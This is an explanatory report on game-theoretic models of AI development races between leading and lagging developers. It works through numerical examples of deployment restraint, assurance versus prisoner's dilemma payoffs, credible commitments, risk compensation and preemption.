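# How a Leading AI Developer's Restraint Depends on What It Expects When Rivals Catch Up

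## The leader's choice, and what promises and signals can change

Companies and states that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete to be first. The leader may have a system that is already useful but that it does not yet understand well enough to run safely. A few more months of testing would lower the danger but would also let a rival come closer. The leader can deploy the system now, at the present level of risk, or hold back by not deploying it even though it is usable.

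The leader is the developer with the more advanced technology, and the laggard is the one behind. There is a gap while one of them is ahead and a tie once the laggard has caught up. These terms follow *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a mathematical model of two states racing for a dangerous technology. Players in the model also choose how much to deploy. Full deployment means the most capable version a developer can build, at the highest risk, and partial deployment means a weaker version that the developer understands better. In practice, "partial" often means instead that a company releases its strong system but limits who can use it or which functions work. This difference matters when applying the models to companies, because a weaker version offers less to misuse or steal, while restricted access leaves the full capability in existence and depends on the restrictions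 holding.

What the leader should do now depends on what will happen if the laggard catches up, so the reasoning has to start at the tie and work back, a method game theorists call backward induction. In an invented example, a disaster is a loss of 1 for each player, winning is a loss of 0, and losing to the rival is a loss of 0.5. The 0.5 is the player's enmity, meaning how bad it thinks it is for the rival to win, on a scale where a shared disaster counts as 1. Full deployment ends in disaster one time in five, and partial deployment one time in twenty.

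If the leader deploys fully at once, it wins unless there is a disaster, so its expected loss is 0.20. If it holds back, it has a 40% chance of making the system safe first and winning with no loss, and a 60% chance of ending up in a tie, where each side is equally likely to win. If the leader expects full deployment at the tie, its expected loss there is 0.20 from disaster plus 0.20 from the chance of losing. Multiplying that total by the 60% chance of a tie gives an expected loss of 0.24 from holding back, so deploying now is better. If it expects partial deployment at the tie, the loss there drops to about 0.29 and the expected loss from holding back drops to 0.17, so waiting is better. The leader's system and the laggard's speed are the same in both cases. In a full race model, which treats this logic more strictly, expected caution at a tie also makes the leader wait.

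The leader needs a reason to think that caution will be in its rival's interest when the rival catches up. Equilibrium matters for this reason: it is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Some races have only a reckless equilibrium. If a race also has a careful one, the outcome depends heavily on what the players believe about each other.

### Dilemma or assurance game

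*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives a compact model that produces both kinds of race. Two countries are racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. They choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

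This example uses A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, and starts with a low shared cost, c = 1. Each cell gives one's own expected payoff and then the rival's.

| | Rival: baseline | Rival: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice: baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Own choice: accelerated | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by accelerating, whether its rival is careful (7 against 6) or accelerates (5 against 3). Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although both would prefer the 6 they would each get if both were careful.

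Raise the shared cost to c = 3 and leave everything else alone.

| | Rival: baseline | Rival: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice: baseline | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Own choice: accelerated | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country now does better to be careful if its rival is careful (6 against 5), but it still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates (3 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt; Abraham and his co-authors use the broader term coordination game. It has two equilibria, one in which both countries are careful and one in which both accelerate, and both countries prefer the first. With these payoffs, a country should be careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two thirds. With the payoffs in the first table, it should accelerate however likely its rival is to be careful.

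In general, the race is a dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating against a careful rival, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds c, and an assurance game if that gain is less than c. The report's title refers to only one of these two results. The model also assumes that a single reckless country causes the full shared cost. Acceleration therefore remains the best reply to acceleration even when c is large, because a country can't avoid that cost once its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one.

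Playing the game more than once helps less than one might hope. If players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, they have no reason for restraint in the last round, so the threat of later punishment is empty in the round before, and the argument runs back to the start. An unknown end leaves room for cooperation among patient players. But the arrival of AGI ends the race, so Abraham and colleagues let it arrive with a fixed probability in each round and let countries earn interim returns until then. Where countries fix their pace in advance, mutual care is stable if

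((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is the interim return when both countries are careful, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. With the payoffs in the first table and p = 0.9, care has to return only about 0.11 more per round than acceleration. At p = 0.5 it has to return 1 more, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems nearer.

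People who write about AI policy often take for granted that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this view and quotes two of its proponents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race because breaking out of it is so easy and so rewarding. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence offers no guide, because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it and leaves the side that abstained with nothing to retaliate with.

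The essay's reply rests on a simple model. If neither side builds, neither gains or loses anything. If somebody builds, there is a probability q of losing control of the system, which brings a loss D for everyone; otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses W. Building against a rival that abstains is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). The harm of losing the race does not enter this formula. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once q exceeds 10%. Ash's claim that q must be well above 50% holds only for someone who thinks losing control is no worse than winning is good.

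That last result is the most useful thing in the essay, because people usually cite fear of losing as proof of a dilemma. The essay's claim about actual decision-makers is weaker. It cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, who have both put the risk at 10% or more, but neither has said how he weighs doom against victory. A reader pointed out in a comment under the essay that someone who expects victory to shape the whole long-term future, or to save his own life from ageing, might set W as high as D or higher. At W = 4D the threshold is 80%. The essay and the RAND model also define restraint differently. In the essay, mutual restraint means that nobody builds, while in the RAND model somebody reaches AGI regardless and restraint affects only the pace. A leader deciding whether to wait a few months is closer to the situation in the RAND model.

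### Binding oneself

Changing what the rival believes may be enough in an assurance game, but in a dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs. A player can change its own through commitment, a step taken now that restricts its later choices or penalizes breaking a promise. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained this with the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

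The trick works only if the buyer cannot undo the bet and the seller can see it. Schelling notes that the seller could defeat it by paying the third person a modest sum to release the buyer. Reputation can replace money as the stake, but only if outsiders can observe both the pledge and the outcome. A developer's promise about its own conduct has both weaknesses, because the developer can often release itself from the promise and outsiders may never learn what it deployed internally.

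A threat or promise is credible if its maker would still want to carry it out when the time comes. A parent's threat to turn the car round and cancel a holiday is not credible if the parent wants the holiday too. Slantchev (2014), in lecture notes, defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if an opponent acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if it complies. A laggard that says "when we draw level, we will deploy only partially" is making a promise. The leader has to judge whether the laggard will still want to deploy only partially at the tie, when the leader has already shown restraint and the laggard can no longer lose that restraint by breaking its word.

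It is unclear how often anyone actually ties their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War crises that states mostly avoid it because they want to remain free to stay out of the wrong war. An AI developer would have a similar motive. If it has bound itself to hold back and its rival turns out to be reckless, it is left with the worst outcome in the table.

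### What talk and costly signals convey

A signal is an action or statement from which others infer intentions or capabilities they cannot see. One kind is plain talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, characterises as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, and a firm with one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she will be truthful about her ability, and the firm can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, the firm learns nothing from her claim of high ability.

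The assurance game above fails this test. If a developer says "we will be careful" and the rival believes it, the developer would want to keep its word, since it gets 6 from being careful and 5 from accelerating. But a developer that intends to accelerate also gains from being believed, since it gets 5 against a careful rival and only 3 against a reckless one. Both kinds of developer would make the same announcement, so an announcement alone may not produce mutual restraint, even where mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

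A costly signal is one whose costs would deter someone who did not mean it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. State leaders tie their hands if they will suffer later for not following through, as when voters punish a broken pledge. They sink costs if they bear them at the outset whatever happens next, as when they mobilise troops. Similarly, a man who tells all his friends that he will give up smoking ties his hands, while a shopkeeper who spends heavily on fittings she could never resell sinks a cost that makes sense only if she plans to stay. In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs with either kind of signal, and leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war. Fearon treats it as a puzzle that real leaders do sometimes bluff. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of signal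 and finds in experiments that all four can improve credibility when the costs are high.

The difference between signalling capability and signalling intention is important for AI developers. Capability is a present fact, so a developer can demonstrate it by letting outsiders test its system. An intention concerns a future choice that outsiders can't inspect, so the developer can only arrange its incentives to make following through the sensible course. One act can also send both signals. A leader that wants credit for holding back must show that it has something to hold back, which reveals to the laggard how large the gap is.

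*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) introduced the first formal model of an AI race and examined whether it is harmless for teams to know each other's capabilities. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety in equilibrium equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.3 with enmity of 0.6 means an even chance of disaster. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half when nobody knows any team's capability to two thirds when everybody knows them all. But the teams choose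 once and simultaneously, and Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic process only as a possible refinement. The leader therefore cannot wait for its system to become safer, the laggard cannot catch up, and the leader's choice cannot depend on what it expects from a later tie.

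## A race model in which expected caution at a tie makes the leader wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper whose results the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) summarises on its website, models how the race unfolds over time, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues does not. Two states compete for a technology that would give its first successful user a decisive military or political advantage, and in any period either state may come to understand the technology better. Waiting therefore allows a state to learn, but it also gives the laggard time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) highlight the role of learning in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when they place the paper among other race models.

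### The rules of the race

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α, whatever its rival does. At the start of the next period, both states see both levels and simultaneously choose what to deploy. In the gap, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. At the tie, both are at level 2.

A state may deploy any version up to its own knowledge level, or hold back. At level 2 it can deploy the weaker level-1 version (partial deployment) or the level-2 version (full deployment). At level 1 it can build only the level-1 version, so a laggard cannot deploy partially, and any deployment carries full risk. The paper illustrates the tradeoff between capability and safety with President Eisenhower's decision to authorise American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded.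 This made the commanders more likely to stop an invasion, but Eisenhower knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

A deployment can cause a disaster, win the race or achieve nothing. The chance of disaster is δ₀ for full deployment and δ₁ for partial deployment. The chance of achieving nothing is σ₁ for the level-1 version and σ₂ for the level-2 version. The percentages below come from the later worked example.

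| Deployment | Disaster | Nothing happens | Deployer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 version, by a state at level 1 (full) | δ₀ = 25% | σ₁ = 50% | 25% |
| Level-1 version, by a state at level 2 (partial) | δ₁ = 5% | σ₁ = 50% | 45% |
| Level-2 version, by a state at level 2 (full) | δ₀ = 25% | σ₂ = 5% | 70% |

The top two rows describe the same version in different hands. Better understanding turns 20 points of disaster into 20 points of victory.

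If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if the first attempt achieves nothing. If they deploy the same version, a coin toss decides who goes first. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it cannot cause a disaster and is certain to win if it gets a turn.

Winning is worth 0, losing −e, and a disaster −1 to each state, where e is the enmity and lies between 0 and 1. If the race never ends, each state gets −q, a smaller loss than −e. One can read e as the largest risk of disaster that a state would run to turn certain defeat into victory, so at e = 0.3 it would accept a risk of up to 30%. Because e is below 1, the model covers only rivals who would each rather see the other dominate the world than see both countries destroyed. Stafford and his co-authors also describe enmity as a measure of desperation. They think the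 United Kingdom would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, while Russia might.

Nobody has measured enmity, e, for any real race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, which in this model would mean an enmity of at least 0.1. Enmity has the most consistent effect of the model's parameters, since raising it either increases the lowest achievable risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

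The paper writes a strategy as three numbers, which give the version a state deploys when it is leading, lagging and tied, in that order. Under (1, 0, 2), for instance, a state deploys partially when it leads, holds back when it lags and deploys fully at a tie. These are Markov strategies, meaning that a state's action depends only on the current knowledge levels and not on how they came about. States therefore cannot reward or punish past behavior, so a laggard that catches up because the leader waited acts just as it would if it had caught up any other way.

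### Where the leader starts to wait

The paper's low-enmity chart holds e at 0.3, α at 0.25, σ₁ at 0.5, σ₂ at 0.05 and δ₁ at 0.05, and varies δ₀, the risk of full deployment. For each δ₀, the chart plots the equilibrium in which a race that starts in the gap is least likely to end in disaster.

| Risk of full deployment | Leader in the gap | Laggard in the gap | Both at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
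| Below about 17% | Full | Full | Full |
| About 17% to 20% | Partial | Holds back | Full |
| Above about 20% | Holds back | Holds back | Partial |

Recomputing the two steps from the rules puts them at 17.1% and 21.0%.

At the lower step, deploying becomes too dangerous to be worthwhile for the laggard if the leader deploys only partially. The leader's behaviour changes at the same point because it was deploying fully largely to go first. When the leader expects the laggard to deploy, it prefers the more capable version so that it gets its turn before the laggard can win or cause a disaster. Once the laggard holds back, the leader has nobody to pre-empt and prefers the safer version.

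At the upper step, the leader goes from partial deployment to none, even though the risk of partial deployment is 5% on both sides of the step. A footnote in the paper attributes the change to what happens at a tie. Once full deployment is dangerous enough, two tied states can settle on partial deployment, so it is less bad for the leader if the laggard catches up. A leader that holds back may reach level 3 before anyone causes a disaster, but the laggard may catch up first. When the leader expects a milder tie, that drawback shrinks and the advantage stays the same, so the leader waits.

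### One tie, two equilibria

The example sets δ₀ at 25%, well above the upper step, and keeps the chart's other values. The sums apply the paper's rules but do not appear in the paper.

Suppose that both states deploy partially at the tie. One goes first and the other gets its turn half the time, so a period brings disaster with probability 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 and a winner with probability 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.675. With the remaining probability of 0.25, nothing happens and the states may learn. At least one of them then reaches level 3 with probability 0.4375, which settles the race, and otherwise the tie continues. Each state is equally likely to be the winner, so any victory costs it 0.15 on average. The value V of the tie to each state therefore satisfies

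V = −0.075 − 0.675 × 0.15 + 0.25 × (−0.4375 × 0.15 + 0.5625 × V),

which gives V ≈ −0.224. If both deploy fully, the corresponding probabilities are 0.2625 for disaster, 0.735 for a winner and 0.0025 for nothing, and the tie is worth about −0.373.

The next table gives a state's payoff if it chooses a deployment level for one period and both states then return to the rival's level.

| | Rival: partial | Rival: full |
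|---|---|---|
| Own choice: partial | −0.224 | −0.469 |
| Own choice: full | −0.264 | −0.373 |

Each state does best by matching its rival in both columns, so both states deploying partially and both deploying fully are equilibria. The tie is an assurance game like the one in the second table of the previous section, and both states prefer the careful outcome. A cautious state does badly against a reckless rival because the rival's more capable version goes first. That version wins 70% of the time and causes a disaster 25% of the time, so the careful state gets its turn only in the remaining 5% of cases.

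*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the same kind of dependence in its model of a moratorium. It gives one threshold for how bad losing control must be for a country to pause if its rival also pauses, and another if its rival races.

One step earlier, in the gap, the laggard holds back in both cases. The leader has two serious options, since full deployment at a 25% risk of disaster is far worse than either. The table shows what each option leads to if the leader sticks with it until the race ends or the laggard catches up.

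| Leader's choice in the gap | Disaster before a tie | Tie | Leader wins before a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| Deploys partially | 7.0% | 13.0% | 80.0% |

Deploying partially exposes the leader to a 7.0% chance of disaster but makes a tie 29.8 percentage points less likely. The leader therefore deploys partially if a tie is worth less to it than −0.070/0.298, or about −0.233, and otherwise holds back.

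The careful tie, at −0.224, is just good enough for the leader to wait. If the leader expects it, holding back is worth about −0.096 and deploying partially −0.099. The reckless tie, at −0.373, falls well short. If the leader expects that one, holding back is worth −0.160 and deploying partially −0.118, so it deploys. The technology and the enmity are the same in both cases, and only the equilibrium the leader expects at the tie differs. Starting from the gap, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 3.7% when the leader expects the careful tie and 10.4% when it expects the reckless one.

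Two thirds of that 10.4% comes from the leader's own early deployment, before any tie. But if the leader held back and the tie then turned reckless, the overall risk would be slightly higher, at 11.3%. A leader that expects recklessness can deploy early partly to avoid this higher risk by ending the race first.

The leader gains only 0.003 by waiting if the tie will be careful, but loses 0.042 by waiting if the tie will be reckless. In the model's equilibria, the leader is certain which tie will follow, but a leader who was unsure would have to be about 94% confident of the careful one before holding back. That figure is so high because the example is close to the point where waiting brings no gain even if the tie will be careful. With enmity at 0.25, about 79% would be enough. Either way, a modest suspicion that the tie will be reckless can be enough to end the leader's restraint.

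### How much enmity restraint can survive

When both deploy partially, a tie is worth about −0.087 − 0.456e to the leader, where e is enmity. The threshold of −0.233 does not depend on enmity, because in the gap the leader can lose to its rival only through a tie. The tie's value therefore falls below the threshold once e exceeds 0.32. Above that level, a leader that fully expects caution at the tie still deploys partially in the gap, because an even chance of losing to this rival is too unpleasant.

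With δ₀ held at 25%, expectations about the tie decide whether the leader waits only in a narrow range of enmity, from 0.20 to 0.32. In that range, the leader waits if it expects partial deployment at the tie. Below 0.20, no state needs to deploy before level 3. Between 0.32 and about 0.39, a careful equilibrium still exists at the tie, but the leader no longer waits for it. Above 0.39, that equilibrium disappears.

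The paper's high-enmity chart, with e at 0.6, fits this pattern. The leader keeps deploying partially even as the risk of full deployment approaches its maximum of 50%, although it expects only partial deployment at the tie. By the formula above, a careful tie at that enmity is worth about −0.361 to the leader, so even a sincere promise of caution from a bitter enemy could leave it unwilling to wait.

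### The desperate laggard

In the model so far, the laggard has held back while behind, and the race has become more dangerous when it catches up. In the worked example, if both expect caution, the risk of disaster is 3.7% while there is a gap and 8.7% at the tie. But the laggard may be the more dangerous party before it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind have given up. A runner who is behind but within reach may see cheating as the only way to win.

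A laggard that is certain it will lose if it holds back expects a payoff of −e. If it deploys, it runs a risk δ₀ of disaster, but with probability 1 − σ₁ the race ends at once without the rival winning. The gamble is roughly worthwhile if e(1 − σ₁) exceeds δ₀. The paper calls 1 − σ₁ low-tech performance, a measure of how powerful the laggard's weak technology is. Enmity (e) and low-tech performance can substitute for each other, but only up to a point. A state will not gamble if it barely minds losing or if its technology hardly ever works, however high the other factor is.

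The paper's second proposition turns this into a rule about ties and gaps. It holds when partial deployment is safe enough, full deployment is of intermediate risk, and knowledge advances either slowly enough or quickly enough:

- If e(1 − σ₁) is at most 2δ₁, nobody deploys before level 3, and neither the gap nor the tie carries any risk.
- If it lies between 2δ₁ and a threshold τ, the laggard holds back, and the tie is riskier than the gap.
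- If it exceeds τ, the laggard deploys in the gap, and the tie is safer.

If both states hold back at a tie, each expects to lose e/2. A state that deploys partially once takes on a disaster risk of δ₁ but, with probability 1 − σ₁, ends the race and avoids that expected loss. It gains if (1 − σ₁)e/2 is greater than δ₁, and this condition gives the lower boundary.

The effect can be large at the values used in the paper's chart on this point, which are δ₀ = 11%, δ₁ = 1%, σ₂ = 75% and α = 1%. Suppose low-tech performance is 14%, so that a laggard's deployment has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 3% chance of winning. At an enmity of 0.5 the laggard refuses these odds, and the same kind of arithmetic as before gives a risk of disaster of about 6.7% from the gap and 6.8% from the tie. At an enmity of 0.9 the laggard accepts them, because knowledge advances so slowly that it would otherwise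 almost certainly lose. The risk from the gap rises to about 41%, while the risk from the tie is still 6.8%. A laggard that caught up could deploy the same version with a 1% chance of disaster.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that race position affected how people played, although an experiment with small stakes can hardly reproduce this degree of desperation.

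In other models, a close race is itself dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, the leader chooses less safety as its lead shrinks, and none at an exact tie. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise that model by adding luck, and they too find that capable states cut corners when they can see that a rival is close. They cite the space race, in which the United States made speed a priority again after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that subsidies narrowing the gap between developers' capabilities encourage corner-cutting when safety and performance conflict strongly.

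The models reach different results largely because they define catching up differently. In the static models, a laggard that draws level gains only a better chance of winning, so it is more tempted to cut corners. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it also gains understanding, which lets it reach its old level of capability at a much lower risk. A state that caught up through its own research would probably resemble the second case. One that stole or copied its rival's system might have the capability without the understanding, and the reassuring result about ties would then be a poor guide.

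The result suggests that when a capable laggard is desperate, other countries might make the world safer by helping it catch up, perhaps through pacts to share knowledge, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and his co-authors are cautious about acting on this. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying.

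### How safer technology can raise the total risk

In the model, making the most capable version safer reduces the chance that a given deployment ends in disaster, but it also makes states more willing to deploy that version. The second effect is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer, and under some conditions it outweighs the first.

The table shows how this works in the worked example as the risk from full deployment falls from 25%, with everything else fixed. Each result is for the equilibrium with the lowest risk. These calculations are also original to this report.

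| Risk of one full deployment | Chance that the race ends in disaster, from the gap |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7% |
| 19% | 9.6% |
| 15% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 6.4% |

When full deployment carries a 25% risk, the danger keeps both states careful. At 19%, they would no longer be careful at a tie, so the leader expects a reckless tie and stops waiting. At 15%, both states also deploy fully while one is ahead. Further safety improvements then reduce the total risk, because states that already deploy fully have no riskier option. But even at 6%, the total risk is still above its starting level.

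The paper proves a result of this kind for the tie, and its numerical calculations find the same pattern in the gap. The problem is less likely when enmity is high, because bitter rivals may already be deploying fully, and safety research can then only help. States in a friendlier race are more cautious to begin with and can relax more, so a safety advance has to be larger to do any good. Stafford and his co-authors apply this to autonomous weapons. Major powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous robots for fear of terrible mistakes, and partial progress on safety might persuade them to go ahead while substantial risks remain. The paper suggests that researchers might sometimes delay sharing such progress until it is large, or work on making a weaker version of the technology safer so that states choose it over the stronger one.

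The advice to work on the weaker version can also fail in the worked example. If researchers cut the risk of partial deployment from 5% to 3%, both the careful tie and partial deployment in the gap become safer, but the second change matters more to the leader. The leader was waiting partly because partial deployment was risky, so it stops waiting, and the total risk rises from 3.7% to about 4.9%.

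Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a sister model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others, with more cautious conclusions. In that model too, competition can wear away the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, much as bolder behaviour offsets some of the benefit of seat belts and cycle helmets. But total risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule determines who wins, and Modeling Cooperation considers such a rise highly unlikely in practice. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* probably exaggerates the effect because a state at level 2 has only two versions to choose from. A slight improvement can move it all the way from the weaker version to the stronger one, when a real developer might become only slightly bolder. There is therefore much better support for the conclusion that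 safety gains will shrink as developers respond to them than for the conclusion that they will backfire.

*AI Safety* (2024) raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on a rival. Chalk helps a rock climber get higher before she falls, which makes the fall worse. A safety measure could do similar harm if it only postpones an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful. Unlike risk compensation, this problem can arise even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the improvement.

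### What the result depends on

In the model, each state always knows its own knowledge level and its rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this unlikely in real races, noting that the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme both ran in great secrecy. They also cite the US Air Force's belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, which Khrushchev encouraged by boasting of mass production. By 1961, when the United States learned of its mistake, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A leader that believes it is behind may gamble when it has good reason to wait. Waiting also becomes harder if the laggard can catch up unnoticed, and Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

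Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states see each other's capabilities with races in which each state sees only its own. In their model, secrecy is safer only if small leads nearly guarantee victory. When luck matters more, openness is safer, because states often discover that they are too far apart for cutting corners to be worthwhile.

The worked example depends heavily on the final level being safe. The leader waits because it has a 57% chance of reaching level 3 before the laggard catches up and then winning at no risk. If deployment at level 3 still carried a disaster risk of about 0.6%, the small advantage of waiting would disappear. With enmity at 0.25, waiting would remain better up to a risk of about 2.2%. In an extension, Stafford and his co-authors treat level 3 like the other levels and report that their results about ties and risk compensation largely survive. Even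 so, a leader that doubts more research will make its system nearly safe has much less reason to wait, however well it expects its rival to behave.

In the model, both states also have the same enmity and play the same strategy whenever they are in the same position. At the tie in the example this hardly matters, since each state wants to match the other anyway. A more important limit is that the leader cannot face a rival with different motives. It knows what the laggard wants, so it never wonders whether the laggard would deploy fully regardless, a doubt that a later section takes up. Both states also learn at the same fixed pace, so the laggard cannot speed up to exploit the leader's pause, and the leader cannot use the pause to concentrate on safety. The main results carry over to more than two racers, but Stafford and his co-authors suspect that extra racers would increase the danger,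 because each has less hope of reaching a safe and effective version first.

The paper's focus on the lowest-risk equilibrium matters most for the leader's decision. The authors say they chose it to study best cases, and they note that real rivals may fail to coordinate on it. In their computations, the best and worst equilibria differ most when each state will refrain from riskier deployment if and only if it expects the other to do so. The low-enmity chart could therefore mislead a reader who took it for a forecast. Full deployment at the tie is an equilibrium across the chart's entire range, even where a single full deployment has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The careful equilibrium also becomes possible once that chance exceeds about 20%. These results come from only one model. *Information in risky technology races*, a post about the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, urges readers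 not to rely too heavily on any specific race model, including its own, and to test the assumptions against real races.

The model's rules don't determine which equilibrium the states will expect. The states cannot talk, sign agreements or build reputations, and their strategies ignore the past. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, among real rivals, a country that refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, and that treating a race as inevitable can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the model, this happens at the tie, where a state that expects its rival to deploy fully has every reason to do the same. The model shows how that expectation affects the leader before the tie, but not how a promise could replace it with a better one.

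The worked example suggests that a bare promise from the laggard would have trouble convincing the leader that the tie will be careful. The laggard's position in the gap is worth about −0.268 to it if the leader waits and the tie is careful, but −0.358 if the leader expects a reckless tie and deploys partially, so a careful laggard would like the leader to believe its promise. A laggard that intends to be reckless would like that too, because it still gets about −0.331 if the leader waits and both states then deploy fully at the tie, and more if the leader remains careful for a while. The promise therefore fails the same test as in the earlier assurance game, and the leader, which needs to be 94% sure, would learn little from it.

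## Models in which fear of being overtaken forces early release

A leader that must be 94% sure that both developers will be careful once they are tied has little room for doubt, and an older family of economic models gives it plenty of reason to doubt. In these models, two equally advanced developers can both deploy, and each fears that the other will deploy first. The models therefore describe the tie itself, not the period before it when one developer is ahead. If they are right about the tie, a leader that expects one has good reason to deploy before it arrives.

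### How preemption uses up the value of waiting

Preemption means acting early to get ahead of a rival. In an invented example, two developers have systems that improve with testing. Deploying first is worth 1 in month 1, 2 in month 2, and so on up to 12 in month 12. Deploying second is always worth 3. If developer A plans to deploy in month 12, B does better to deploy in month 11 and get 11 instead of 3. A foresees this and moves its plan to month 10, so B moves to month 9. The planned date keeps moving earlier until month 3, when going first is worth no more than going second. If both had waited until month 12 and tossed a coin for first place, each could have expected 7.5.

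In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption leaves the first and second mover equally well off, as it does here. But they also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt the technology together at a late date.

A developer may not know whether it has a rival. *Playing with ghosts in a Dynkin game* (2019) analyses that situation and finds that neither player can safely fix a date in advance, because a rival that does exist would move just before it. Patent-race economists also use the word preemption for a lead that makes rivals give up, which leaves the leader with no need to hurry. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can be enough to do this, depending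 on whether the laggard can leapfrog the leader.

### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) adds a catastrophe that harms both players. Two states can each deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the game. After τ years of safety research, the system is safe with probability π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning, so each further year raises that probability by less than the one before. If two years of research give an even chance of a safe system, four years give 75% and six years 87.5%.

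The expected payoffs are

first mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Here V is the value of a safe AGI, S is the second mover's share of it, D is each state's loss from a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deploying. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

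Deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds a higher threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which does rise with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The next table applies Tan's formulas to invented numbers: V = 60, I = 10, a 50% chance that the system is safe, and no payoff for the second mover.

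| | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −30 | −480 |
| Payoff if the rival deploys first | −50 | −500 |
| Advantage of going first | 20 | 20 |
| Suicide region (values of V) | 20 to 120 | 20 to 1,020 |

A catastrophe ten times as costly leaves the advantage of going first at 20 and makes the suicide region ten times as wide.

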